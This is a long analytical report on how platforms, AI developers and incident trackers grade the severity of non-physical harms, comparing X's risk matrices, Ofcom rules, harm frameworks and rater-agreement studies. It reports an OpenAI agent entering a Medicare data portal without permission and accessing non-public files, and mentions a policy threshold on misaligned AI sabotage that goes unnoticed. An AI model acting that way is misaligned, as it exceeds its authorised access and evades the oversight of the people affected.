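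X graded none of its safeguards as optimised or weak in 2023, so it didn't use the outer columns and these results remained theoretical. Its final levels all came from the three middle columns, where a single step often changes the result. A later section takes up the more general problem of whether it makes sense to multiply ordinal levels at all.

### How much depends on one grade

A reasonable disagreement about one input could have put X's residual risk for gender-based violence in any of three levels. If X had graded the probability 5, meaning that incidents happen every day, the inherent risk would have been 20 (critical) and the residual risk 15 (high). If it had graded breadth 2, severity would have fallen to 3 and the residual risk to 9 (low). A control score of 2 would also have made the residual risk low.

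Readers can't settle that disagreement from the published report. X writes that it suspended accounts and removed posts for sharing private intimate images in the first half of 2023, but the public version omits the numbers. If there were several cases a day, the probability should have been 5.

The probability scale suits rare accidents better than harms on a large platform. People published about 500 million posts a day on X in 2023, so most kinds of abuse probably occurred daily. X gave seven of the 15 risks the top probability, and the scale can't distinguish harms that occur once a day from those that occur 10,000 times a day. However, X chose 3 for the rights and protection of minors, which covers incidents such as bullying and exposure to self-harm content. A 3 means that an incident may occur within a month. X estimated that about 2 per cent of its EU users were minors, or over a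 million people, so it is hard to believe that these incidents happened only monthly. A probability of 5 would have raised the residual risk from low to medium.

Elections show the clearest inconsistency. X writes that a risk to democratic processes is "almost certain" to materialise, given the European Parliament elections due in 2024. "Almost certain" is the name of probability level 5, but X scores the same risk as 4 in its table and reports the residual risk as high. With a probability of 5, the inherent risk would have been 20 and the residual risk 5 × 4 = 20, which is critical.

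X scored its safeguards against child sexual abuse material at 2.5, although its control scale has only whole levels, and labelled them "defined", the name of level 3. This made the residual risk 12.5, or medium. A score of 3 would have made it 15, or high, the same as terrorist content. X may have had good reasons for rating these safeguards better than "defined", since it reviewed every user report of such material and used shared databases of known images.

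The control levels mostly describe how well the company has organised a safeguard. X says it also considers effectiveness, but mentions it only in the description of the best level. A team could document a procedure thoroughly, train staff in it and follow it every day, and still miss most intimate images shared without consent. X acknowledges that its software may miss such images, and a control level of "defined" doesn't show how many get through.

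### What X changed in 2024 and 2025

In its second assessment, X reduced the 15 risks to 13. It merged respect for private and family life into gender-based violence, and illegal goods into consumer protection. It also sorted residual risks into three priority tiers, with critical and high risks in Tier 1, medium risks in Tier 2 and the rest in Tier 3.

Merging two risks can hide one of them. In 2023, the residual risk was medium for illegal goods and low for consumer protection. In 2024, the combined risk was low. X described this as a marginal increase because it compared the combined risk with consumer protection alone, but it was a decrease from the 2023 grade for illegal goods.

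X also changed two components of severity. In assessing gravity, it now gives more attention to harm to vulnerable groups. It now defines breadth as how far harmful content reaches users in the EU, and uses the number of user reports as one indicator. X concedes that this indicator is imperfect, since people may report some kinds of content more readily than others.

Under the new definition, breadth for intimate images is the number of viewers instead of the number of victims. Reach is a better measure for hate speech or false health advice, where the audience may also be the victims. User reports have a further weakness for intimate images, because a woman can't report a picture she doesn't know about.

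Under the new definitions, X raised the gravity of gender-based violence from high to very high and lowered its breadth from high to "low to moderate". Its reversibility grades ranged from "possibly remediable" for some violations of privacy to "not remediable" for non-consensual nudity. The overall severity stayed high, so a reader who saw only that grade would not know that two of the three components had changed. If X kept its 2023 weights, the average would be between 3.6 and 4.2, which rounds to 4.

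The control grade stayed at "defined" too, and this time X gave a specific reason. It said that many of its safeguards in this area might count as "managed", but that it did not proactively look for non-consensual nudity. On the 2023 grid, a "managed" grade would have made the residual risk low, so this gap in protection kept it at medium.

X reported that residual risk fell in five areas, including hate speech, child sexual abuse material and elections. It attributed the improvement partly to better safeguards and partly to a more refined evaluation method. Since it changed both in the same year, nobody can tell from the grades how much safer the platform became. Recalculating the 2023 scores with the new method would have helped separate the two effects.

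X (2025) kept the 2024 method, which should make those two years easier to compare. Residual risk fell again for elections and stayed the same for every other area. The grades for gender-based violence didn't change, although X wrote that generative AI may make people more likely to create such content. X had also connected its systems to StopNCII, a service that helps platforms recognise intimate images that victims have flagged. Changes like these can easily fail to show up on a five-level scale, especially if a better safeguard partly offsets a growing danger.

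In the same report, X says it estimates probability from the number of enforcement actions it takes, such as removing posts and suspending accounts. This is an odd basis for inherent risk, because enforcement is a safeguard. If X cut its moderation staff, it would remove fewer posts, and the estimated probability could fall even as abuse became more common. The problem is worst for non-consensual nudity, because X still did not search for it proactively and depended on someone reporting the image. The public version also omits the enforcement totals and report counts behind the grades, which limits what outsiders can check.

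### How other companies grade severity

Watolla compared the risk assessments that social media companies published in 2024. LinkedIn, Meta, TikTok and X each used five levels of severity, Pinterest used four and Snapchat three. Google used no levels. For probability, she counted three levels at Snapchat and four at LinkedIn, TikTok and X, which would mean that X had dropped one since 2023.

The companies also build severity from different components. Google considers reversibility and what it calls scope. Meta considers scope, the nature of the impact and who suffers it. TikTok also considers the nature of the impact and who suffers it, along with how many people in the EU the harm reaches and whether it affects individuals or society more broadly. In Watolla's account, Google and X are the only two of the four companies that include reversibility as a separate component, although Recital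 79 specifically mentions it. Meta and TikTok consider who the victims are, which the recital doesn't mention. X added that component only in 2024.

Companies also use the same terms differently, which makes their scores harder to compare. TikTok uses "scope" for breadth, while X uses it for gravity. X's Tier 1 contains its most urgent risks, but at Meta a higher tier means a higher risk. TikTok bases "probability" partly on how much of the content it has seen in the past, Google bases it on likelihood and frequency, and Meta and Snapchat base it on likelihood alone.

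A residual grade can lose a lot of information, as Meta's results show. According to Watolla, Meta put the inherent risk on Facebook at tier 5 for child sexual abuse material, tier 4 for hate speech and tier 2 for intellectual property infringement. After safeguards, all three were at tier 2. Meta may well be right that its safeguards against abuse material are far stronger than those against intellectual property infringement, but someone who saw only the residual tiers would conclude that the two problems deserve equal attention. The UN test would still put abuse material first, because each remaining case does much more harm to its victim.

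Meta's tiers for Instagram differ slightly from its tiers for Facebook. On Instagram, child sexual abuse material has an inherent risk of tier 4, and intellectual property falls from tier 2 to tier 1 after safeguards. Because Meta uses one rubric for both services, these differences may reflect real differences between them. A regulator would find it harder to compare Instagram with Pinterest, which graded the spread of illegal content as a whole. Pinterest gave it a probability of 2 and a severity of 3 on four-level scales, and arrived at a medium inherent risk and a low residual risk. Those grades can't be converted into Meta's tiers, and they don't show how Pinterest would grade child sexual abuse material separately.

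Companies also choose which risks to grade. Meta added a category for deceptive and misleading content, which covers fraud and other deception for personal gain. Watolla suggests the addition may reflect how large the problem is on Meta's services. A company that looks for more risks will find more, so a long list of high grades could mean that the platform is dangerous or that the assessment was careful.

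### Ofcom's more prescriptive approach

The United Kingdom gives companies less freedom than the EU does. Its Online Safety Act requires services to assess each kind of priority illegal content separately, and the communications regulator Ofcom tells them to rate the risk of each as high, medium, low or negligible. Because intimate image abuse is its own category, a service can't give it a single grade together with gendered hate speech and the exposure of private information, as X does in its EU assessment.

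Ofcom's guidance describes the kinds of evidence that point towards each risk level, and the levels have fixed consequences. A service with a medium or high risk of at least two kinds of illegal content counts as "multi-risk", and Ofcom's codes of practice recommend additional safeguards for it. Ofcom defines a large service as one with more than 7 million monthly UK users, while X gives no figure for its "moderate number of users". X cites Ofcom's consultation on illegal harms as a source for its revised 2024 method, so the British approach has already had some influence on an EU assessment.

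Common risk levels make it easier to compare two services and to notice when one of them has skipped a harm. Each company still grades itself, though, and has to judge whether its evidence amounts to a medium or a high risk. Because each level has fixed consequences, companies also have a reason to prefer the lower one. A company on the border between low and medium for its second kind of illegal content can avoid the multi-risk label by choosing low, and Ofcom would have to examine the evidence to show that the choice was wrong.

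## How do AI developers and incident trackers grade non-physical harms?

Social media companies can usually see the post they are grading. AI developers often have to decide how a model should respond before any harm has happened, and they may never learn what a user did with the answer. If the man in the running example asks a chatbot for a caption that will humiliate his former partner, the developer's software may detect the request, but nobody at the company sees the post, its 400 viewers or the woman's reaction. Incident trackers, by contrast, grade harm that people have already reported.

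### Anthropic's harm framework

In 2025, Anthropic, which develops Claude, introduced a general framework for assessing harm. According to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic's New AI Harm Framework Invites Risk Nuance to Today's Models*, it covers five kinds of impact: physical, psychological, economic, societal (affecting communities and institutions) and individual autonomy (affecting personal decisions and freedoms). For each kind, Anthropic considers seven factors: likelihood, scale, affected populations, duration, causality, the technology's contribution and the feasibility of mitigation.

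That list omits reversibility and may omit gravity, since "scale" could mean either gravity or breadth. But it includes the technology's contribution, which the UN test lacks. The man could easily write a cruel caption himself, so a chatbot that writes it for him adds little. If he had no intimate photograph and a model made a convincing fake from the woman's holiday pictures, the technology would contribute nearly everything. This factor helps a developer decide what to prevent, but it doesn't show how bad the harm is, since she might suffer as much from the fake as from a real picture.

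Anthropic attaches no levels, weights or thresholds to these factors. Its *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) calls the framework a "structured lens" rather than "a formal grading system". This avoids the odd results that X got from its formula, but it also leaves readers no scores to recalculate, as they could with X's. Two Anthropic employees could agree about every factor in the caption request and still disagree about whether Claude should refuse it.

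The framework affects users through Anthropic's rules and their enforcement. Anthropic checks conversations as they happen with classifiers, which are Claude models prompted or trained to spot particular violations. When a classifier flags something, the company can add instructions to steer Claude's answer or, in narrow cases, stop Claude from answering. It can also warn the user or, in severe cases, close the account. These responses range roughly from mild to harsh, so they are some evidence of how Anthropic ranks harms.

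Anthropic can sometimes choose a safeguard without grading the harm. Before the 2024 US election, it worked with the Institute for Strategic Dialogue to find out when Claude might give outdated information. It then added a banner that directed people with election questions to authoritative sources. Because a banner is easy to add, Anthropic didn't need to estimate how much a wrong polling date would harm democracy.

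### Thresholds for catastrophic harm

Anthropic has a more formal policy for the worst harms. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect from 8 July, covers "catastrophic risk", meaning the most severe potential harms from advanced AI, such as existential threats or the fundamental destabilisation of global systems. The policy has four thresholds, and each describes what an AI system can do:

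| Threshold | Capability | Harm at stake |
|---|---|---|
| Known chemical or biological weapons | Significantly helps people with basic technical training to make and use them | Catastrophic damage |
| New chemical or biological weapons | Replaces the scarce experts a well-funded team would otherwise need | Consequences comparable to COVID-19 or worse |
| Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | Could plausibly carry out sabotage if it pursued that goal | Much higher odds of a later global catastrophe |
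| Automated research | Does or dramatically speeds up the work of top research teams | Threats to international security or the global balance of power |

The policy's most exact numbers concern capability. For AI research, Anthropic considers the threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. It also considers the threshold met if AI advances by two years' worth of progress in one year, provided that automation plausibly explains much of the speedup and the trend seems likely to lead to further acceleration. If a normal year brought a ninefold gain in effective computing power, doubling the pace would bring an 81-fold gain in a year.

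The policy gives no such numbers for the harms. COVID-19 is a familiar comparison, but the pandemic killed millions of people and also caused loneliness, lost schooling and lost income, and the policy doesn't specify which of these consequences count. A large enough non-physical harm could qualify, since a sudden shift in the balance of power need not injure anyone. The policy sets no separate threshold for widespread distress among a chatbot's users.

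The sabotage threshold concerns actions that would "irreversibly" raise the odds of a catastrophe. Anthropic adds that irreversible sabotage would generally mean sabotage that nobody notices, presumably because engineers can correct a tampered model once they find the tampering. But the woman in the photograph still can't undo the harm to her, even though she noticed it the next morning.

The four thresholds in Anthropic's scaling policy don't cover harmful manipulation, in which an AI system influences people's beliefs or choices in damaging ways. Anthropic assesses it under a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, along with cyberattacks, weapons, sabotage and loss of control. The company also studies discrimination, child safety and election integrity outside the scaling policy.

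The law gives developers little help in grading ordinary non-physical harms. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) write that California's law on frontier AI requires reports only of catastrophic-scale harms, security breaches and loss of control, and that New York's will do the same from 2027. The EU's AI Act covers more companies, but Mengesha and colleagues argue that its definition of a "serious incident" excludes many harms most people would call serious. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI adds a duty to keep monitoring the riskiest models after release. It doesn't specify how to analyse the data, so two developers monitoring the same harm could report results that aren't comparable.

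### OpenAI's guides to distressed conversations

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives more detail about one group of psychological harms. It covers three kinds of conversation: those that suggest psychosis or mania, those about self-harm or suicide, and those that suggest emotional reliance on the chatbot. For each, OpenAI writes a detailed guide, or "taxonomy", to the signs in a conversation and to good and bad responses. The guide to emotional reliance, for example, distinguishes healthy use from signs that someone prefers the model to real relationships or neglects their obligations.

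OpenAI writes the guides and reviews its definitions with outside mental health experts. It draws on a network of nearly 300 physicians and psychologists who have practised in 60 countries. For this research, more than 170 of them wrote ideal responses, analysed or rated the model's responses, or advised on the approach.

The company also estimated how often the signs appear. Platformer converted the shares of users into numbers of people, based on 800 million weekly users at the time:

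| Sign | Share of weekly users | Approximate number of people |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

One person can show several of these signs, so the three groups overlap and can't be added up. The signs are also so rare that the estimates are sensitive to small errors in detection. For example, a detector might find 90 per cent of users with signs of psychosis or mania and wrongly flag 1 per cent of everyone else. Among a million users, it would correctly flag 630 of the 700 affected people, but also about 10,000 others, so only about 6 per cent of the flagged users would show the signs. OpenAI acknowledges this difficulty and warns that its figures may change materially as its methods improve.

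Even perfect figures would show how many users are in distress, not how much harm ChatGPT does. Many users presumably had their problems before the conversation and might be no worse off, or better off, after it. Grading the harm would require estimating how the same people would have fared without the chatbot.

OpenAI measures the quality of the responses instead. It estimated that an update to its GPT-5 model cut the share of responses that fell short of its guides by 65 per cent for both mental health emergencies and self-harm, and by about 80 per cent for emotional reliance. Psychiatrists and psychologists also reviewed more than 1,800 responses to difficult conversations and found 39 to 52 per cent fewer undesired responses from the updated model than from GPT-4o, an older model.

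Like Meta's error rates, these percentages don't show how serious the remaining failures are. OpenAI counts responses that "do not fully comply" with its guides, so a response that doesn't suggest a helpline could count the same as one that encourages a suicide plan. Grading the severity of each failure would fix this, if graders could agree on the grades.

The clinicians agreed in 71 to 77 per cent of cases about whether a response was desirable. Some of that agreement would happen by chance, since two people guessing at random would agree half the time. OpenAI describes the reliability as "fair". The figures don't measure whether the clinicians would agree on how much harm a bad response does.

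Emotional reliance is especially hard to judge from one exchange. A user who writes once that she prefers talking to ChatGPT may be joking, but if she writes it every night for three months, there might be reason to worry. OpenAI says that recognising risk that becomes clear only over time is a "difficult, long-term challenge". Its later work on the problem has concentrated on self-harm and harm to others, and it has also developed tests that simulate long conversations about mental health.

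### From the CSET taxonomy to the MIT tracker

The AI Incident Database collects public reports of harm involving AI systems. The MIT AI Incident Tracker grades those reports by severity, using categories mostly from a framework by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University.

CSET divides harm into tangible harm and intangible harm, which it defines as harm that people can't directly observe or that has no material or physical effect. Tangible harm is easier to detect, so data on it are more consistent and less noisy. This is a practical reason to begin with injuries and property damage, but a database that records them more reliably will make intangible harm look rarer than it is. The framework covered kinds of harm before degrees of harm, and CSET's *Adding structure to AI Harm* lists severity and spread among the framework's future features.

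An earlier CSET scale, which the AI Incident Database still displays, gave each incident one overall grade from "negligible" to "critical". Injuries to people counted as "moderate", and the death of a small number of people counted as "severe". Damage to civil liberties or political interests had to be significant and at least regional to count as severe. The humiliation of one person, however extreme, therefore could not be graded as high as a single death. The definitions also covered harm that "nearly" happened, so a near miss could get the same grade as an accident.

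The tracker's makers replaced the single grade with a separate grade for each kind of harm. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Harm Taxonomy*, the tracker now has 13 categories, each with five levels from "negligible" to "catastrophic". Ten categories, including privacy, civil rights and democratic norms, come from CSET's taxonomy. The tracker's makers added psychological harm, child sexual exploitation and abuse, and epistemic harm (broadly, damage to people's ability to know what is true).

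MIT FutureTech, a research group at the university, published definitions of the levels for the ten original categories as part of a related survey, in which experts estimated how much harm 24 AI risks might cause by 2030. Four of the categories show how differently the same five words can work:

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Privacy | Democratic norms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible | None to minor injuries | Under $10,000 | None, or a contained breach of basic data | None to minor violations |
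| Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Identifiable data on up to 1,000 people | Election interference and widespread misinformation campaigns |
| Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Identifiable data on up to 1 million people | Systematic voter suppression |
| Severe | Mass casualties, up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Data on more than 1 million people | Breakdown of democratic institutions |
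| Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion to over $10 trillion | Total surveillance state or global loss of privacy | Global democratic collapse |

On this scale, the photograph would be a "minor" privacy harm, because it exposes identifiable information about one person. A leak of 1,000 customers' names and addresses would get the same grade. The privacy levels depend almost entirely on how many people are affected, so a rater cannot record that an intimate picture is worse than an address. Under the UN test, the photograph can count as severe.

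Election interference also counts as "minor". The levels have to cover everything from a small local problem to the end of democracy everywhere, so few are left for the range in which most real incidents fall. This may suit a survey about the worst that AI could do by 2030, but it is less useful for recording everyday incidents.

Numerical thresholds make some categories easier to grade, but they can leave gaps. A loss of $50 billion fits no level, because "severe" ends at $10 billion and "catastrophic" starts at $100 billion. The levels for human rights rely more on adjectives. "Significant to severe restrictions affecting thousands" are minor, while "major to widespread rights violations affecting thousands" are substantial. Two careful readers could easily put the same case in different levels, since both levels involve thousands of people and "severe" doesn't obviously mean less than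 "major".

Reversibility appears only in the definitions for environmental damage, although it is at least as relevant to a leaked photograph as to a polluted river. A loss of privacy or money does not get a lower grade if it can be fully repaired.

### How a language model assigns the grade

A language model grades the harms described in reports that people submit. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes the original version, which Mylius built with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet. The model first summarised all the reports about an incident and identified the harms they described. It then graded each harm in a separate step, using only structured information, because commentary in the original reports had contributed to misclassifications. The model also wrote a short justification for each decision so that people could trace mistakes.

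Spot checks suggested that the model's severity grade was one or two levels away from a human's for about 20 per cent of incidents. On a five-level scale, that can be a large error. One level can separate a breach affecting 1,000 people from one affecting a million, and two levels can separate an accident without deaths from mass casualties. Mylius found that the model and human raters disagreed more often on qualitative categories than on quantitative ones. The tracker later added psychological and epistemic harm, where disagreement is probably also more common.

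Arcola AI now builds and runs the tracker's software. The tracker's makers at MIT AI Risk Initiative write that the software agrees with the consensus of human experts about as well as two independent experts agree with each other, and they promise an article on this. However, the initiative's *How is AI harming us?* describes a systematic validation study as not yet complete. One of the two pages may be out of date. Even if the first is right, that level of agreement is reassuring only if the experts agree closely with each other.

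Researchers also use the grades. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026) uses data on 1,498 incidents from June 2026 to extend AI Harmonics, a method for comparing harms from ordinal grades. Each incident had separate grades for direct, indirect and inferred harm in the ten original categories, or 30 grades per incident and 44,940 in all.

For direct financial harm, 1,166 of the 1,498 incidents were at level 1 and only ten at level 5. Level 1, "negligible", includes incidents with no reported harm of that type, so a fake political video that cost nobody any money can share a level with a $5,000 fraud. The grades therefore don't show how often AI incidents cause small losses.

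### Harms that build up over many events

The tracker leaves out diffuse harms, which accumulate over many events, because it grades one incident at a time. The MIT AI Risk Initiative gives the example of workers losing their jobs to AI. Epistemic harm can also accumulate this way. One fabricated news story may mislead a few hundred readers for a day, but thousands of such stories over several years might make people doubt accurate news too. Each story could get a "negligible" grade, and no incident's grade would reflect the loss of trust.

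Mengesha and colleagues point out that incident databases that rely on news reports contain too many sudden, dramatic events reported in English and too few slow, widespread ones. Reported incidents may also rise because journalists pay more attention, more people use AI, or each use has become more dangerous.

A single database entry can also represent one victim or thousands. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found two matching entries for 2024, both individual suicides, and 12 for 2025. The 2025 entries represented between 10,014 and 110,025 harmful conversations. Six of the 12 concerned individual people and account for almost none of that total. Three others were composites, including one based on OpenAI's statement about its users.

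Mylius and other researchers propose tracking one precisely defined harm over time and dividing the amount of harm by exposure, the number of opportunities for it to occur. Suppose harmful conversations rose from 100 to 200 in a year while relevant conversations rose from 1 million to 3 million. The rate would have fallen from 100 to about 67 per million, and they would call the trend "mitigating". If the rate and the exposure both rose, they would call it "escalating". The researchers don't classify a trend when even experts can't narrow an estimate to within a factor of 100.

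This method can detect a harm that grows slowly across millions of conversations, which no grade for a single incident can do. It also doesn't require deciding whether self-harm is worse than fraud, because it compares each harm only with its own past levels. A government that has to prioritize one over the other would still need to judge how severe each is.

### Grading the Medicare breach

In 2026 an OpenAI agent, an AI system that carries out tasks with little supervision, broke into a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) dates the breach to June, while AsiaOne's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026) dates it to 18 July. The portal held aggregate data about health spending. The agent accessed public and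 non-public files, according to iTnews' *Australian Medicare data portal "infiltrated" by OpenAI agent*. SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) quotes Prime Minister Anthony Albanese as saying that "no personal information is believed to have been accessed at this stage".

On MIT FutureTech's scale, the privacy harm would be "negligible", because that level covers a contained breach of basic data and the agent apparently saw no information about identifiable people. Albanese described the direct effects as minor, so physical harm, financial loss and infrastructure damage would presumably also be "negligible".

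The privacy grade could change as investigators learn more. The harm would be "minor" if the files identified 500 patients, "substantial" if they identified 50,000, and "severe" if they identified 2 million. Hollingworth (2026) reports in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* that three other government systems were potentially compromised, so the breach may also have extended beyond one portal.

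According to Information Age, Albanese also called the incident "completely unacceptable". This is consistent with his view of the direct effects. An AI agent had entered a government system without permission, and OpenAI took months to disclose it. Kobie (2026), in *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*, describes the delay as a main cause of officials' anger. If the agent had reached patients' records, those patients would not have known for months that they needed to protect themselves. The breach may also have weakened Australians' trust in how their government protects health data, but the tracker leaves out diffuse harms of this kind.

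CSET's older scale might have produced a higher grade because it counted damage that nearly occurred. An assessor could argue that an agent inside a health department's system came close to a serious privacy breach, but would have to decide how close. The original version of the tracker's software would probably have removed the word "unacceptable" as commentary before grading the harm. That makes sense for a record of damage done, but a regulator who used those grades to choose which incidents to investigate would put the Medicare breach near the bottom of the list.

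## Do different people give the same harm the same grade?

People agree fairly well about what kind of harm they are looking at, and often about which kinds are worst. They agree much less about how severe a particular case is, even when they are specialists trained on the same grading rubric.

### How researchers measure agreement

The simplest measure of inter-rater agreement is the share of items to which two people give the same grade. This share can overstate how consistently they grade, because some matches happen by chance. Suppose two moderators each pick 10 per cent of reports at random and call them severe. They would still agree on about 82 per cent of all reports, mostly ones that both called "not severe".

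Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement that would occur by chance. The formula is κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ), where P is the observed agreement and Pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. If two moderators agreed on 88 per cent of reports, and chance alone would produce 82 per cent agreement, kappa would be (0.88 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.33. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Fleiss' kappa is a version for three or more raters, and weighted kappa gives partial credit for grades that are close but not identical.

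Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. Researchers can use it with any number of raters, even if some grades are missing, and can count a gap of three levels as worse than a gap of one. A negative alpha means that raters disagree more than they would by chance. The intraclass correlation is roughly the share of variation in grades that comes from differences between items rather than from differences between raters or random error.

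All these statistics depend on the items as well as the raters. If the items in a sample are all about equally harmful, even small differences between raters produce a low agreement score. Results from different studies are therefore only roughly comparable.

### How closely trained raters agree

*DisaBench* (Kim, Tanase and Mallon, 2026) studied harms that chatbots can do to disabled people. Four raters, with experience of disabilities including low vision and mental health conditions, graded 175 prompts. Some prompts were everyday questions, such as how a blind person can cook an egg, while others asked for reasons why people with visual impairments should not vote. The raters graded severity as mild, moderate or severe in three respects: how quickly someone should respond, the legal consequences and the harm to the person.

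Raters agreed more on the type of disability a prompt concerned (alpha = 0.86) than on the three severity grades (alpha = 0.43 to 0.56). They also scored how harmful each prompt was from 1 to 5. One rater's median score was 2 and another's was 4, but the two ranked the twelve categories of harm almost identically, with a correlation of 0.99.

That shared ranking may be enough to order a moderation queue. It is less useful if a company acts on everything graded 4 or higher, because the stricter rater would grade at least half of the prompts that high and the more lenient rater far fewer. The ranking also compares each category's average over ten or more prompts, and these averages hide disagreements about single prompts.

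Kim and colleagues also report that each rater gave the highest scores to categories close to their own disability. This is hard to reconcile with a correlation of 0.99, since four raters with nearly the same ranking should have the same categories at the top. Perhaps the differences were too small to change the order much.

Agreement was similar in *The Body as Status* (Curry, Chu and colleagues, 2026), in which 16 experts, including clinical psychologists and social workers, graded 2,210 TikTok fitness videos. The experts first practised on 20 to 30 examples and discussed their questions as a group. Two of them then graded each video from 1 (not harmful) to 5 (extremely harmful) for how it might affect an impressionable young man's body image. The intraclass correlation was 0.41.

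The two grades were within one point of each other in 69 per cent of cases, compared with the 52 per cent expected if two people chose among five levels at random. In the remaining 31 per cent of cases, the experts' grades for a video were at least two points apart, such as a 2 and a 4.

Raters agreed more closely in *FIGS* (2026), which used a four-point scale to grade sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to flatter users or agree with them too readily. They chose the same level slightly more than half the time and were within one point of each other in 92 per cent of cases. Random choices would be within one point about 63 per cent of the time.

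People seem to agree least about harms they have to imagine. In 2024, seven researchers with experience in responsible AI graded 989 harms that AI features might cause, with three raters per harm. Their average weighted kappa was 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity, barely better than chance. For example, three raters graded the severity of possible damage to a journalist's reputation from an incorrect AI summary as 1, 3 and 4 on a four-point scale. They may have pictured different events, since the description didn't specify how wrong the summary was or who read it. Companies face a similar problem when they grade inherent risk.

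### Two studies of suicide risk

Raters with clinical expertise can agree very closely or very little, depending on the question. In *Beyond the Flag* (2026), three raters independently used a clinical rubric to sort 20 social media posts into four levels of suicide risk. Their weighted kappas were between 0.94 and 0.96. Each pair disagreed on only two or three posts, and never by more than one level. Twenty posts is a small sample, and this form of kappa penalises one-level gaps only lightly, but the result shows that people can sometimes grade psychological risk consistently.

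Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, found almost the opposite. Three certified psychiatrists used a shared rubric to rate eight aspects of safety and quality in 360 chatbot responses to invented messages about mental health. Their agreement, measured by intraclass correlation, ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, below the 0.40 that researchers often treat as the minimum. For one aspect, alpha was −0.20, so the psychiatrists disagreed more than they would have by chance. They disagreed most about responses to messages about suicide and self-harm, and least about those on ADHD.

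The raters' tasks probably explain much of the difference in agreement. The raters in *Beyond the Flag* looked for signs of risk in what someone wrote, and their rubric sorted those signs into levels. The psychiatrists had to judge whether a reply would help or harm a person they knew little about. That judgement depends on what happens next and on how they think clinicians should treat people in crisis. OpenAI's clinicians, who agreed in 71 to 77 per cent of cases, also judged replies, but they only had to decide whether each one was desirable.

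Even psychiatrists who can examine a patient often disagree on the diagnosis. Jafari and colleagues cite field trials of the DSM-5, the standard American manual of mental disorders, in which kappa ranged from 0.20 to 0.78 across diagnoses.

### Do simpler questions help?

One way to get more agreement is to ask easier questions. In *Beyond Truth Discovery*, Yao, Dasari and colleagues (2026) collected false claims from Reddit posts about two hurricanes and the 2025 California wildfires. Three raters gave yes-or-no answers on whether each of 600 claims was believable and whether believing it would have high-risk consequences, instead of grading severity directly.

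Fleiss' kappa for harmfulness was 0.76 for the hurricane claims and 0.62 for the wildfire claims. For believability, it was 0.71 and 0.66. These figures are well above those for severity in most of the other studies.

Under the rubric, a claim is harmful if believing it could plausibly put people at risk by changing what they do about things like evacuation, medical care or access to food and aid. For example, the claim that the US disaster agency FEMA is deliberately refusing to help hurricane victims is harmful because people who believe it may not apply for aid. A claim that President Biden was slow to return a governor's calls is not harmful under this definition, because it would mainly affect people's opinion of him.

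Yao and colleagues chose yes-or-no questions partly to avoid asking raters for "subjective distinctions regarding the exact magnitude of consequences". A rumour that costs one family an aid payment therefore gets the same label as one that sends a whole town towards a fire. The combined answers rank claims that are both believable and harmful at the top, and claims that are neither at the bottom. They don't show whether a believable but harmless claim ranks above a harmful but implausible one.

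So some of the agreement probably comes from leaving out the hardest part of the judgement. It's difficult to tell how much, because the raters did not also grade the same claims on a five-level scale. But a simple format doesn't guarantee agreement. When pairs of raters in the disability study labelled 525 chatbot responses as harmful or safe, their kappa averaged 0.31. Kappa was 0.09 for responses that pitied or glorified disabled people, and highest for physical harm and stereotyping. "Could this make someone ignore an evacuation order?" is easier to answer consistently than "Is this pitying?", although both are yes-or-no questions.

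A platform could break down the photograph in the running example the same way. Reviewers would probably agree about whether it shows an identifiable person and whether she has asked the platform to remove it. Their answers would help the platform decide what to do, but would not show whether she is embarrassed for a week or afraid to go home.

### A survey in eight countries

For *Understanding international perceptions of the severity of harmful content online*, Jiang, Scheuerman and colleagues (2021) surveyed 1,696 Facebook users on how they grade 66 kinds of harmful content. They recruited about 200 people in each of eight countries: Brazil, Egypt, India, Indonesia, the Philippines, Turkey, the United States and Vietnam. Each person saw a random 33 of the 66 kinds, so each kind got about 100 answers per country.

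Every question described a post, such as one calling people from a certain country insects. Participants said how much they would fine the person who posted it, and how much Facebook should spend to remove it immediately, ahead of other content. They could enter any amount, including zero. Jiang and colleagues used money because someone who thinks one harm is a hundred times worse than another can't express that on a five-point scale. They averaged the two amounts to get a severity score. For comparison, they also asked participants to rate how upsetting each post was on a five-point scale.

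No two countries produced the same ranking. Correlations between countries' rankings ranged from 0.63 for Egypt and Vietnam to 0.89 for India and the Philippines. Countries agreed most about the mildest and most severe content and least about the middle. Every country ranked clickbait last or second to last. The rankings of sexualised content about minors and depictions of self-injury each differed by 45 places between the countries that ranked them highest and lowest. The greater agreement at the extremes is partly because content near the top or bottom of the overall ranking has little room to move further in that direction.

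The photograph's grade would also depend on the rater's country. Egyptian participants tended to rank non-consensual intimate images of adults as more severe than participants elsewhere did, while those in Brazil and the United States tended to rank them as less severe. The researchers did not ask participants for their reasons, and they warn against explaining such differences with cultural stereotypes.

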